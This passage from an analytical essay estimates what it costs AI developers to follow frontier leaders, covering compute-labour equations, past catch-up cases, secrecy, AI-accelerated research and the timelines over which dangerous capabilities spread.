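Labour here includes work by AI systems. By this equation, a follower with as much labour as the leader but a tenth of its research compute improves its methods about a third as fast (0.1^0.45 = 0.35). It would need 6.6 times as much labour to match the leader's pace.

Even that may be too generous, because enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips in this equation. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out a stricter formula, which economists use for inputs that substitute poorly for one another. With equal weights it reads:

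progress = (0.5 × labour^ρ + 0.5 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.2

If computing stays fixed, unlimited labour raises progress to 0.5^(−5), or 32 times its present speed, close to Forethought's ceiling of about 30 times. In this model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute needs about 80 times the leader's labour to keep up. A follower with less than one thirty-second of the leader's compute cannot keep up, however many researchers it hires.

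Nobody knows which equation is more accurate, but MiniMax's accounts fit the first one badly. Under Greenblatt's exponents, a company that minimised its costs would spend 55% of its research money on labour, whatever the level of wages, but MiniMax spent 19%. Perhaps chips limit its research more than the equation implies, or AI does some of its labour and the accounts record that as computing. Either way, a follower shouldn't expect to make up for a shortage of chips by hiring more people.

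These equations describe the pace of new discoveries, so they matter most to a developer trying to reach the frontier. Matching one existing model takes a fixed amount of work, which even a slow laboratory can finish.

### The formula against past cases

Four past cases give a rough test of R, the price of the final run. The predictions use a sixfold yearly gain. The first two cases compare dollars, and the last two compare FLOP.

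| Leader and follower | Lag | Leader's run | Predicted follower's run | Actual run | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, MosaicML | 2 years | $4.6 million | $130,000 | $460,000 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3, OPT-175B | 23 months | $12 million | $390,000 | $1.7 million | 4.4 |
| o1, DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | 4 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 | 6 months | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 0.2 |

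The GPT-3 prices in the first two rows differ because different people estimated them. The first row comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which reports that the American company MosaicML claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its price two years later. Epoch AI's count for o1 is as speculative as its count for GPT-5.

For the GPT-3 cases, the formula underestimates the cost of a run by a factor of about four. A threefold gain, the historical estimate from 2024, would have given $510,000 and $1.5 million, close to the actual costs. That agreement is partly luck, because Meta's team deliberately copied GPT-3's recipe and saved money mainly through better chips. OPT therefore provides little evidence about algorithms.

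For R1 and Kimi K2.5, the formula predicts about five times the actual cost of the run. No plausible yearly rate of efficiency improvement could close this gap, since R1's saving would require a gain of more than 600 times a year. The followers seem to have made a large saving all at once. Some of it could come from distillation, and some from an efficient mixture-of-experts design. The leader may also have trained more wastefully than it needed to, as the first to try something often does. Matching a leader on published tests is also easier than matching it at everything.

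These cases also include only followers that succeeded. Nobody publishes the price of a failed attempt to match o1, so the table makes following look more reliable than it is. The formula estimates the cost of the final run to within a factor of about five, and four cases are too few to be confident even in that range.

The cases can't test s, because the project totals for GPT-3 and OPT-175B already rest on an assumed overhead.

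### Where the formula breaks down

Secrecy is the hardest factor to quantify. A follower's gain depends on methods reaching it, and the leaders now publish little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how closely one of them guards its methods. Anthropic gave the evaluation group wide access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently expects that followers would save a good deal if they knew what it knows. Outsiders can't tell how much followers would save, or observe how much of the information leaks.

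The formula also handles talent poorly, because it counts staff as a sum of money and leaves out what they already know. Few people have run a very large training job, and most of them already work for the leaders. *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that the leaders can pay whatever it takes and often hire researchers away from rivals. Many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, have come from the companies with the most computing. Some people do leave the leaders for followers, such as those who moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, and a few such hires can help a follower more than a year of experiments would.

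AI systems now do part of the research themselves. AP (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tadepalli, METR credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. He argues that the true share is below half, because when its researchers become more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more chips, and those chips account for some of the speed-up. In a July note, METR (2026) had guessed that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would double the overall pace. Greenblatt's equation gives about the same result (3.5^0.55 ≈ 2.0).

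The effect on a follower depends on which AI systems it can use. A leader can use its strongest models for research before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. A follower can pay for the released models, so it quickly gets some of the benefit and more work from its engineers for the same pay. If AI speeds up progress only at the leader, the frontier moves away faster while the cost of matching an old model stays the same. If the discoveries spread as well, that cost falls by more than sixfold a year. In September, Anthropic proposed a set of measurements for all leading laboratories to publish. One of them, the share of research that AI performs, would help forecasters choose between these cases.

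Chip access is a simpler source of error. For a developer under export controls, R should be the cost of the run on the chips it can get, and outsiders rarely know that cost.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

Pilz and colleagues explain why followers can keep catching up with old models without catching up with the leader. They write performance as a function of the money invested in computing:

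performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The inner function f_h turns money into computation, and it improves as hardware gets cheaper. The outer function f_a turns computation into performance, and it improves with better algorithms. When either one improves, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given investment buys more performance (the performance effect).

The access effect can be large. Training a network to 93% accuracy on a standard image recognition test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the leader benefits from the same improvements. For what it spent last year, it can now train a better model, so it discovers the next capability first.

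Leaders also keep raising their budgets. The price of the most expensive known run has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4. If that continues, a leader that spends $200 million today would spend $400 million next year and $800 million the year after. Meanwhile, the cost of repeating today's model would fall to $33 million and then to $5.6 million, so the frontier run in two years would cost about 140 times as much as a copy of today's model. Epoch AI also expects better algorithms to raise total spending, in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, contrary to the view that sent Nvidia's shares down in January 2025.

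The lead does not always last, because some tasks have a ceiling above which a better model is no more useful. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much by spending more on it, and others eventually catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to lose their advantage in such fields, except where they have locked in customers. But in trading or litigation, where the only aim is to beat an opponent, a small lead can be worth a great deal.

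For dangerous capabilities, the access effect is the one to watch. An attacker needs a model that is good enough to do harm, and it makes little difference to the victim that someone else has a better one. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to come across most such capabilities first, which leaves a period for preparing defences before smaller actors can train an equal model. The formula gives a rough length for that period. If B is what an actor can spend on research compute, it can match a model costing L after

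t = ln(L × (1 + s × e) ÷ B) ÷ ln g

The table applies this to the $200 million run with MiniMax's level of experiments.

| Budget for research compute | Wait at sixfold a year | Wait at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| $10 million | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| $1 million | 3.8 years | 6.2 years |

The waits apply to actors that train their own model. Any wait can fall to zero if a model's weights are released or stolen. Pilz and colleagues also consider theft.

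### What a forecast should contain

A forecast of who can build a model should give a range of costs. For the one-year follower, past cases suggest a final run costing between about $7 million and $150 million, and experiments could multiply that by 1.9 to 10.4. If the limits of each range are treated as the 10th and 90th percentiles of independent, skewed distributions, the median cost of research compute is about $150 million, with an 80% interval of roughly $25 million to $840 million. That interval is uncomfortably wide, but both $5 million and $5 billion fall well outside it.

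A forecast should draw separate curves for the falling cost of a fixed capability and the rising cost of reaching the frontier. A single curve fitted to the costs of training runs mixes the two, because some runs are leaders' and others are followers'.

Each route to a capability needs its own estimate, since the formula covers only training from scratch. For a developer that distils a closed model, R is perhaps several times smaller, but the estimate has to include the chance of losing access to that model. For a developer that starts from open weights, a forecaster has to predict the publisher's strategy rather than chip prices.

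Counting the organisations that can meet the minimum commitment is more informative than dividing a budget by the cost of a run. Repeating the $200 million model a year later takes a cluster of about 5,600 H100s, or 0.04% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The five frontier developers that Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division) together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. Other companies' services occupy much of the rest, but enough chips exist for many more followers. Most big companies and many governments could sign a contract for $135 million.

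Far fewer organisations, twelve in all, have shown that they can use such a cluster well. They are the five leaders, six Chinese developers that stayed within about eight months of the frontier, and Amazon. Twelve is a minimum for the number that could follow the frontier a year behind, because some organisations with the money and staff have never tried. Fewer can compete at the frontier itself, where the largest laboratories now plan data centres and other infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Perhaps only the five leaders can commit that much. DeepSeek's $12 billion would pay for one attempt.

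The same calculation applies to governments that want to monitor training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses yearly gains of threefold in algorithms and 1.3-fold in hardware. Together, these gains reduce the value of the hardware needed for a fixed capability by a factor of 3.9 a year, so inspectors looking for that capability have to monitor ever smaller clusters.

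### Questions to ask of a published figure

These questions sort out most published costs. A developer's technical report often answers the first three, and the others usually need outside evidence.

1. Which model does the figure describe, and did its developer start from an earlier model whose training someone had already paid for?
2. Which stages does it include: pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, failed runs?
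3. Is it a rental price, a share of purchased hardware or a cash bill? If it is a rental price, what would the same chip-hours cost today?
4. How much did the developer spend on research compute in the same year, and how many other models shared it?
5. What would a newcomer have to sign or buy before the run could start, and would anyone sell it the chips?
6. Which data, code, weights or answers from other models went into the training, and can the next developer still get them?
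7. What did the model match, on whose tests, and how long after the leader?
8. Who released the number, and would a lower or a higher one have suited them better?
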